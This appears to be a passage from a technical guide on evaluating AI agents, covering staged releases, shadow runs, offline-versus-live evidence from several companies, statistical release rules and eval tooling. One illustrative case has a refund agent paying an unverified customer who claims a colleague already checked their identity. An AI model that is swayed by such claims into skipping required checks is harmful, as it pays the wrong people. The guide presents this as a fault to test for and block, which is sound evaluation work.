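The strongest objection to live experiments is that failures affect real customers. A gradual release limits the damage by giving the new version to a small share of customers first and raising the share only if nothing goes wrong. Nubank launched each version of its card-delivery agent to 1% of traffic. GitHub tested a change to Copilot's command-line agent on its own staff, then on some public users, before releasing it to everyone.

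A 1% release is too small to detect slight improvements. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a week, it would need 32 weeks to collect 3,200 runs of the new version. But it can detect serious faults within a week. Suppose the shop withdraws the new version if at least 20 of its first 100 runs fail. A version that fails 10% of the time would trigger this rule by chance in about one in 500 releases, while a version that fails 30% of the time would trigger it 99% of the time. In that week, the version that fails 30% of the time would give about 30 customers a bad experience, compared with 3,000 in a full release.

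Those 30 customers didn't volunteer to test the new version. The shop can further limit the harm to them by lowering the new version's refund limit, letting it take only actions that staff can reverse, and making it easy to reach a person.

Teams should keep monitoring results as a new version reaches a larger share of users. VS Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that a faster connection to the model shortened waiting times in an A/B test and that the gain held in the wider release.

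### Why shadow runs are hard for agents

In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of each live request, but only the old version's answer reaches the customer. This works well for a system that answers single questions, but less well for the refund agent, because it both takes actions with real effects and holds a conversation.

If the shadow version could reach the real payment service, the headphones customer would receive $84 twice. The shop could block the shadow version's refund call, but the agent might react to the error by apologising and transferring the case to a person, which it wouldn't have done in live use. The shop could instead return a simulated success, but when the agent looks up the order, it may find no refund, or find the live version's refund and conclude that the customer has been paid twice.

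The conversation diverges even earlier.

| | Live version | Shadow version |
|---|---|---|
| After the complaint | Asks whether the customer wants a refund or store credit | Asks for the order number |
| The customer's reply | "A refund, please" | The same words, which don't answer its question |
| Next action | Refunds $84 | Asks for the order number again |

The shadow version looks clumsy here only because the customer was replying to a different agent. To continue the run fairly, the shop would need a simulated customer and a private copy of the order records. The run would then be an offline eval that starts from a real request. Keeta tests new versions in such a simulation, partly because running them against production systems would expose sensitive data and cause uncontrolled side effects. Two versions' conversations can still diverge from the same start, but the simulated customer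 and database respond to each version's own actions.

Shadow runs remain useful for measuring what happens before the paths separate, including crashes, response times and the agent's first decision. The shop can also give the shadow version the live conversation up to each step and record its next action without executing it. This compares many decisions on real cases, but it doesn't show whether the shadow version can recover from its own mistakes, because the conversation always follows the live version's path.

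### What published live experiments found

*Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, reports offline and live results from Cursor's tests of semantic search, which lets an agent look for code by meaning instead of exact text. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports both kinds of results for several changes to Copilot CLI, its command-line agent. The table lists these tests with others published by Cursor, GitHub and Nubank.

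| Agent and change | Offline result | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, semantic search | 12.5% higher accuracy on questions about code | 0.3% more of the agent's code kept, or 2.6% in large projects |
| Cursor, Composer 1.5 trained on users' reactions | No significant decline required before release | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups |
| Copilot CLI, line numbers removed from files | Model cost about 5% lower | Model cost about 3% lower |
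| Copilot CLI, less use of helper agents | Passed regression tests and benchmarks | 23% fewer tool failures per session |
| Copilot in VS Code, 13 default tools instead of 40 | Success rate 2 to 5 points higher | Responses 400 milliseconds faster |
| Nubank's card-delivery agent, best versions against the first | Failure rate 20 to 25 points lower | Satisfaction 37 points higher, self-service 29 points higher |

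All these figures come from companies writing about their own products, and none of the reports gives the number of users or a confidence interval. Companies can also choose which measure to publish. For the smaller toolset in VS Code, GitHub reports a higher success rate on benchmarks, but for the live test it reports only a shorter delay, so these results don't show whether real users' tasks succeeded more often. GitHub's report on the helper-agent test is more complete because it also gives a 5% shorter wait at the 95th percentile, near the slowest sessions, and says quality did not decline.

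Cursor's live gain was much smaller than its offline gain because the live test covered all requests, including the many that need no search. According to a reply in the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor's agents now use a fast text search instead, and the company no longer builds the index for semantic search.

Much of Nubank's 37-point gain may come from new tools. The first version could only look up help articles and transfer customers to a person, while later ones could track a card and send a new one. Versions with fewer offline failures got higher satisfaction scores, but the bank had already used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked any of those.

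GitHub reports a live test that contradicted its offline evals. Copilot had repeatedly rewritten the instructions for launching helper agents until they were about half as long, and the short version passed the offline evals. In the live experiment, helper agents that should have run in parallel ran one after another, because the rewriting had turned cautious advice into a strict rule. GitHub stopped the experiment, wrote an offline test for the behaviour, and replaced the rule with one sentence: "Independent agents can run in parallel; consider side effects." The corrected version cut the cost per active hour by 2.9%. GitHub also tested instructions in Copilot CLI that were modelled on a success in Copilot's code review, but didn't release them because they raised costs.

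Keeta's simulated and live results also seem to conflict. The company was replacing GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own. After the first round of retraining, the share of simulated conversations with confirmed faults fell from 6.4% to 4.4%, but in live use the model fell further behind GPT-5.4 in satisfaction, from 4.6 points to 8.0. This is weaker evidence than GitHub's case. The first gap had a p-value of 0.03, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. If the second gap was measured no more precisely, chance alone could explain the change.

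By the fifth round, Keeta's model was 1.7 points ahead, with a p-value of 0.47. Jiang and colleagues call this parity, but by the same calculation the confidence interval runs from about 3 points behind to 6 ahead. The company's saving is more certain. Fully replacing GPT-5.4 cuts the cost per service order by 70.5%.

Meta's study is the largest comparison of offline and live results, with 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. A classifier read the assistant's answers in 4,832 fixed test cases and predicted whether a user would come back within six hours. Li and colleagues used earlier experiments to calibrate the classifier's score to predict the change in engagement (how much people use the assistant) over seven days. They froze the calibration and tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

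| | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a clear effect | 72 | 75 |
| Live effect in the same direction | 24 | 58 |
| Live effect in the opposite direction | 31 | 0 |
| No clear live effect | 17 | 17 |

All 31 wrong predictions came from the 35 comparisons between models of different capability levels. Most of the correction came from the calibration's term for capability level. In the other 78 comparisons, neither score predicted the wrong direction, and the calibrated score was right only 25 times, compared with 23 for the raw score. An offline score that works for prompt changes may therefore fail when the company changes the model.

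Li and colleagues computed every prediction before its experiment began, though they planned the analysis afterwards. Their method also predicts engagement, not correctness. For a refund agent, engagement can rise when correctness falls, because a customer who comes back within six hours is probably still waiting for the money.

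## Combining the methods to decide on a release

Offline and live results can disagree. GitHub's shortened instructions passed the offline evals but failed in the live experiment. The shop therefore needs a fixed order for running its checks and a rule for acting on the results.

### The evaluation cycle

1. The shop runs its offline suite on the current version and the new one.
2. It compares the results with a release rule that it wrote before the run.
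3. If the new version meets the rule, 1% of customers get it, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong.
4. Graders score the live runs of both versions.
5. Staff read a sample of traces every week, together with customers' complaints.
6. Staff turn confirmed live failures into offline tasks, which the next version has to pass.

| Step | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline suite | How both versions handle identical requests, including dangerous ones, before any customer is at risk | Requests that nobody thought of |
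| Release rule | Whether the results meet a standard set before anyone knew them | Faults outside the listed criteria |
| Gradual release | How the new version works with real customers and the real payment service | Small differences and rare failures |
| Live scoring | How often the agent fails on the actual mix of requests | Failures that the graders can't recognise |
| Reading traces | New kinds of failure, and how they came about | Anything outside a small sample |
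| New offline tasks | Whether a repair works and keeps working in later versions | Failures that haven't happened yet |

Keeta splits the offline stage into two checks. Jiang and colleagues first run each new version through simulated conversations and check the business outcome, such as whether the agent took the required steps and avoided prohibited ones. They then inspect every decision in the traces of those conversations. Only versions that pass both checks reach customers.

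Reading and trying out an agent's work can expose faults that don't show up in live statistics. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. It is not a full agent, but GitHub tests it in a similar sequence. In an A/B test, an early version caused no significant decline in any of the measures GitHub uses to block a release. But staff who kept using it noticed that it often wrote the right line in the wrong place, such as a password field above the e-mail field. GitHub retrained the model on corrected examples and built a 19-case offline test for such faults, which it ran on later versions before they could advance.

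When the shop turns a live failure into a task, it should first run the task on the version that failed. If that version fails 30% of the time, ten runs have a 97% chance of reproducing the failure at least once, so ten passes suggest that the task leaves out whatever caused it. Staff should also write a few variants of the task and withhold some from whoever makes the fix.

Nubank describes this work as two loops. In the fast loop, an offline failure leads to a change in one part of the prompt and a new test, while in the slow loop, live results lead to larger changes such as a redesigned tool. Gupta and colleagues write that changing one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the entire prompt. Skipping the full retest is convenient during development but risky before a release, because a few words in a system prompt can alter behaviour elsewhere. The shop should rerun the full regression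 suite before releasing the change to customers.

### Version A or version B?

Suppose the shop has tested its current agent, version A, and a new version, B, on 100 tasks, with three runs per task. The results are made up for this example.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 84% | 88% |
| pass^3, the share of tasks passed in all three runs | 71% | 69% |
| Runs that paid before checking the customer's identity | 0 of 300 | 1 of 300 |

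If the shop releases whichever version has the higher average, it releases B. Skipping the identity check loses 4 of 12 points on the rubric used earlier, but doing so in one run out of 300 lowers the average by only 0.1 percentage points. If the shop makes the identity check a gate, so that a single breach blocks the release, it keeps A.

The shop should check how certain each row of the table is before accepting either answer. Suppose the standard error of the rubric difference is 1.2 points after pairing the tasks. The 95% confidence interval for B's lead is then about 1.6 to 6.4 points, so the lead is probably real on tasks like these.

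The difference in pass^3 is much less certain. If A alone passed eight tasks in all three runs and B alone passed six, the standard error is 3.7 points and the interval runs from 9 points worse to 5 points better. Rejecting B for any drop in pass^3 would mean reacting to noise, but the shop can't conclude that B is just as consistent. GitHub's Copilot team likewise doesn't treat the absence of a significant decline as proof that a version is acceptable. It delays a release if the confidence interval includes a serious decline.

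For a workable rule, the shop has to decide how large a drop it would tolerate. If the limit is 5 points, the current data are not enough to tell whether the drop exceeds it. If the observed gap stays at 2 points, the shop would need about 600 tasks for the interval to exclude a drop of more than 5 points.

### What no violations in 300 runs can prove

The breach counts differ by only one. If both versions broke the identity rule once in 300 runs on average, A would still get through 300 runs without a breach 37% of the time. So we know B can break the rule, but we can't conclude from this difference that A is safer.

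How bad could A be? If its true breach rate is p, it gets through n independent runs without a breach with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, A's breach rate could be as high as 1%. The last column of the next table assumes 10,000 refund conversations a week.

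| Runs without a violation | Highest plausible rate | Violations per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. GitHub surveyed about 200 staff who had used the final version of its Copilot model for a week, and none of the 25 who replied thought that quality had declined. The exact upper limit on the share who thought so is 11.3%, while the approximation gives 3/25, or 12%. Both figures assume that the 25 are typical, but those who chose to answer may differ from the rest.

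The shop's 300 runs also aren't independent, because they cover only 100 tasks. On BABA-Bench, a model that broke a permission rule in a case usually did so in at least two of its three runs. If the same request triggers the breach every time, the shop has in effect tested only 100 situations, and the upper limit is closer to 3%.

A rule of "no violations in the suite" also rewards small suites. An agent that breaks the identity rule in 0.1% of runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation, but only a 5% chance of completing 3,000, so a team that tests more thoroughly is less likely to get its agent released. Setting a maximum violation rate and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below it removes the incentive to test less.

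*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a threshold of this kind for a customer-support agent, a 5% limit on critical errors. Experts reviewed 722 segments of the new agent's conversations from an A/B test and found critical errors in 0.7% of them, with an interval from 0.3% to 1.6%. This was well below the limit, so the agent passed, and the company kept monitoring it for about five weeks after the release. A 5% limit would be far too loose for the shop's identity rule, because it would allow 500 payments to unverified people every week.

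### The data that would settle it

The easiest next step is to read the trace of B's one breach. Suppose the customer had written "your colleague already checked my details", and B treated this as proof. The shop can then write 30 requests with similar claims and run each version ten times on each request. If B breaks the rule in 45 of the 300 runs and A in two, the new version has a specific weakness that the shop can fix. If both break it in about 40, the old version already had the same fault, and keeping A would not prevent these breaches.

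Better than choosing between the versions, the shop can enforce this rule in the code of `process_refund`, as with the $100 limit, so that the tool blocks every refund until the software has recorded a successful identity check. The shop then has to rerun the suite and check what B does when the tool blocks a refund. If B asks for the missing details and the rubric lead holds, the shop can release B to 1% of customers.

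False alarms become a problem when a rule needs a model judge. A judge that wrongly reports a violation in 1% of clean runs would report at least one violation in 95% of 300-run suites, even if the agent never broke the rule. A person therefore has to read each reported violation before it blocks a release.

### Do several layers catch what one misses?

Anthropic compares the methods to layers in the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering. Each layer has holes, but when a failure slips through one, another can catch it. This works less well the more the methods miss the same failures.

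Suppose a release goes through three checks, each of which catches 80% of faults. If the checks miss faults independently, only 0.8% of faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. If they all miss the same faults, for example because they rely on the same judge, 20% get through, the same as with a single check.

| How the checks' misses overlap | Faults that pass all three |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% |
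| Half of each check's misses are faults that none of the three can detect | 10.1% |
| Identical | 20% |

In the middle row, none of the three checks can detect 10% of all faults. Each check catches 80 of every 90 remaining faults, so together they miss almost none of these, and nearly all the faults that get through are the undetectable ones. A fourth check of the same kind would still let 10% through. A different kind of check that catches only half of all faults, including half of those the others can't detect, would cut the total to about 5%. Checks designed to cover each other's gaps can even do better than independent ones, because if no fault gets past more than one check, none gets past all three.

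Using the same judge for offline and live scoring can easily create such a blind spot. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example from his research at Spotify in which a judge recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's. A true improvement of 2 points then appears as a drop of 0.25 points. The judge would make the same mistake on live conversations, so the shop would wrongly take its offline result as confirmed and reject the better version.

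The Copilot case supports Anthropic's claim, since staff caught a fault that the A/B test had missed. But staff and usage statistics are very different checks, and one case doesn't show how often two checks miss the same fault. The shop can measure this by putting 100 runs with known faults through both checks. If each check misses 20 runs and the misses are independent, about four runs will get past both. If 15 get past both, the second check adds little, and the shop should replace it instead of adding a third.

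Extra layers also block good work. Three independent checks that each wrongly stop 5% of sound versions will together stop 14% of them.

### Do offline scores predict live results?

Judges can agree with people about individual replies and still poorly predict the effect of a release. For example, a judge may correctly score version B higher for explaining refunds, but customers may write again just as often because the bank takes as long as before. Schultzberg argues that a release decision needs evidence that changes in the offline score have predicted changes in the live result across earlier releases of the same kind.

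His method uses the company's past A/B tests, each of which gives an offline gain and a live gain. From these pairs, the company estimates the probability that a new change with a given offline gain will have a live benefit. If that probability is at least 90%, the company releases the change without an A/B test. If it is at most 10%, the company drops the change. Otherwise, it runs an A/B test.

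Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented support agent and 200 past changes. The average change raised the offline score by 0.5 points and the share of problems solved by 0.05 points. The prediction for a new change is

expected live gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (offline gain − 0.5)

An offline gain of 2 points predicts a live gain of 0.19 points, give or take 0.22, which leaves a 19% chance that the change doesn't help. The company can release a change without an A/B test only if its offline score rises by at least 2.94 points, and can drop one without a test only if the score falls by at least 3.02. About 14% of changes meet the first threshold and 6% meet the second, so 80% still need an A/B test. These figures assume a fairly strong relationship, in which offline gains explain 60% of the variation in live gains.

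Noise can make a useful offline score look worse than it is. In the same example, measurement error in both numbers would reduce the apparent 60% to 24%. This matters for interpreting the Copilot results. GitHub compared five offline benchmarks with live measures for 20 versions of the model that went through full A/B tests, and none of the associations it reports was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But it analysed two development phases separately, with mostly eight to ten versions in each. With ten versions, a correlation needs to be about 0.65 to reach significance even before the correction. GitHub had also used offline tests to choose which versions to try live, which narrows the range of scores and weakens any correlation. So the benchmarks may have had some predictive value, but GitHub's data can't establish that.

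Nubank calls its correlation strong but gives no coefficient, and its screening of versions limits the evidence in the same way. Meta's larger study also compared its calibrated score with five other offline evaluators in use at the company. Li and colleagues rated them by F1, which is high only if an evaluator predicts most of the real effects and few false ones. On 157 comparisons, the calibrated score had an F1 of 72%, while the other five ranged from 0% to 47%. The test was of predicting engagement, and some of the other five may have been built to measure quality instead.

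Schultzberg's test on real data shows how an eval can fail to predict outcomes because it measures the wrong thing. He used 183 experiments in which the news site Upworthy tried different headlines, and had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks, although both measurements were fairly precise. Clear headlines don't necessarily get more clicks, so this result isn't evidence against agent evals in general. The release rule still sensibly sent every change to an A/B test.

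Offline scores can also be wrong because they rely on simulated customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries play the customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. For American participants, success rates differed from the simulated ones by an average of 15 percentage points across levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, but only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of this discrepancy is probably a selection effect, since an agent will tend to do better on any new attempt at tasks chosen because it failed them five times in a row.

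The gap also varied with the customer's dialect. The agent succeeded in 51% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was off by 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. An offline score that predicts the average live result could therefore hide poor service to some customers. Where the law allows, the shop should check whether live results differ between groups.

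Few companies have 200 past A/B tests to learn from, and a small record makes mistakes more likely. In Schultzberg's simulations, a rule meant to keep bad releases to 5% exceeded that rate for 20% of companies with 100 past tests and 6% of those with 400. Mixing different kinds of change adds to the risk. He constructs two groups of changes in which offline and live gains are unrelated, but pooling the groups produces a squared correlation of 0.81. The shop should therefore keep separate records for new models, prompt edits and new tools.

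A company that skips A/B tests for promising changes stops learning whether those changes work. If large offline gains no longer lead to live gains, the remaining tests may not reveal it. Schultzberg's remedy is to A/B test a random share of the changes that qualify for direct release. The shop has only a handful of past releases, so it can use offline results to rule out bad versions and choose which one to try, then use the live comparison to decide whether to release it.

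### What teams report doing

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. Among the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on human checks, 52% on model judges and 42% on rules. Respondents could choose several methods. With so few answers, the true share relying on human checks could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

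Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark set (a prepared collection of tasks with expected results) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams gave practical reasons for not having a benchmark set. In regulated fields they had no public data to start from, and in one case every client had its own tools and needed its own tests. For an agent that handles insurance cases, the first reliable feedback may also be a financial loss months later.

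Human checks in this study often happened during live work, when an agent proposed an action and an expert approved or rejected it. This protects the customer and produces a record of rejected proposals, which the shop could turn into offline tasks. Every interviewed team with a model judge also used human review. Some sent experts the cases where the judge had low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest.

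Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their professional networks, and the teams they interviewed were concentrated in the Americas. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners think, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

A larger survey gives a somewhat different picture. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* collected 1,340 responses from 18 November to 2 December 2025.

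| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Some form of logging or tracing | 89% |
| Offline evals | 52.4% |
| Online evals | 37.3% |
| Online evals, among those with agents in production | 44.8% |
| No evals | 29.5% |
| No evals, among those with agents in production | 22.8% |

In the survey, many more teams record what their agents do than grade it, and over a fifth of those with agents in production don't evaluate them at all. Only about a quarter of the respondents who run evals use both offline and online ones, so most don't complete the cycle described above. Human review (59.8%) and model judges (53.3%) are both common.

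LangChain sells evaluation tools, and people who answer its survey are probably more interested in evals than the average developer, so the true rates of use may be lower. Among respondents, 63% worked in technology and 49% worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. The two surveys also measure different things, so a team that checks ten examples before each release could report offline evals to LangChain and still not have a benchmark set as Pan and colleagues define it. Both surveys date from 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then.

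### What it costs and who looks after it

Staff time usually costs more than computing. Suppose an offline run costs 10 cents and a model judge adds 2 cents. Running 200 tasks five times costs $120. If staff read 100 of the traces at six minutes each, the ten hours cost $400 at $40 an hour. These prices are invented, and long coding tasks can cost far more per run, but the high cost of staff time is why teams cut back on reading first. They should save on runs instead, for example by trying each small change on 20 tasks and running the full suite only on versions that might be released.

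GitHub's figures show how much such screening can reduce the number of A/B tests. Its two Copilot phases involved 208 reinforcement-learning runs, each with many intermediate versions of the model, but only 24 candidates reached an A/B test. The 19-case test helped to narrow the field. Scores on it varied from 14 to 19 between saved versions, and both released models had the top score in their training runs. The top score among many versions is partly luck, so the later, larger tests are necessary.

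Choosing cases well can also save money. In an exploratory comparison at Meta, Li and colleagues carefully chose 250 conversations, continued them for three simulated turns, and used 1,000 scoring calls to evaluate them. This predicted live results slightly better than scoring 5,000 conversations once (an F1 of 79.8% against 77.6%). However, they picked the winning approach on the same data, and the benefit of the extra turns was uncertain on a broader set.

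A suite also needs an owner, because policies change and tasks go out of date. After trying several arrangements, Anthropic gave a dedicated team responsibility for the infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the evals. It encourages salespeople and customer-support managers to contribute tasks with the help of a coding agent. In the shop, the support manager could own the refund policy and the expected results, while an engineer maintains the code that runs the tasks. Someone whose bonus depends on releasing version B shouldn't decide whether its identity breach counts.

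### Keeping the evals when the tool disappears

Many teams run their evals on a vendor's platform, which the vendor can close. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 3 June 2026 that it was ending its Evals platform. Existing evals became read-only on 31 October, and the company set the shutdown for 30 November. The closure covers the dashboard, the API and the graders for eval workflows.

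OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source program that keeps an eval's prompts, test cases and grading rules in a file that developers can store with their own code. OpenAI's migration guide (2026) describes how to recreate each eval by hand. OpenAI warns that scores based on text similarity may change, and advises developers to validate any recreated grader, especially a model judge, before using it to detect regressions. A team that moved in November without validating its new grader couldn't tell whether a three-point drop came from the agent or the grader. The safest course is to run the old and new systems on the same saved traces while both still work.

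A team that switches to the replacement still depends partly on the vendor. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was buying Promptfoo, the company behind the replacement. OpenAI says it will continue the open-source project, and a team that keeps its evals in files can move them to another tool if OpenAI stops.

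Providers also retire judge models. Nubank's published judges ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027. Any team that still uses it as a judge has to choose another model and measure the new judge's error rates against human labels.

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, by Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), proposes a common interface for any agent to report its visible output, tool calls and information for auditors, so that the same checks could run on agents built with different software. The researchers have written adapters for four popular frameworks, but describe the protocol as an early proposal and have not yet tested it empirically.

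Without waiting for a standard, the shop can keep its tasks, expected results, traces, human labels, grading scripts and judge prompts in ordinary files it controls, and use a vendor's platform only to run the evals and display the results. The human labels deserve the most care, because they take the longest to replace and the shop needs them to validate every new judge.
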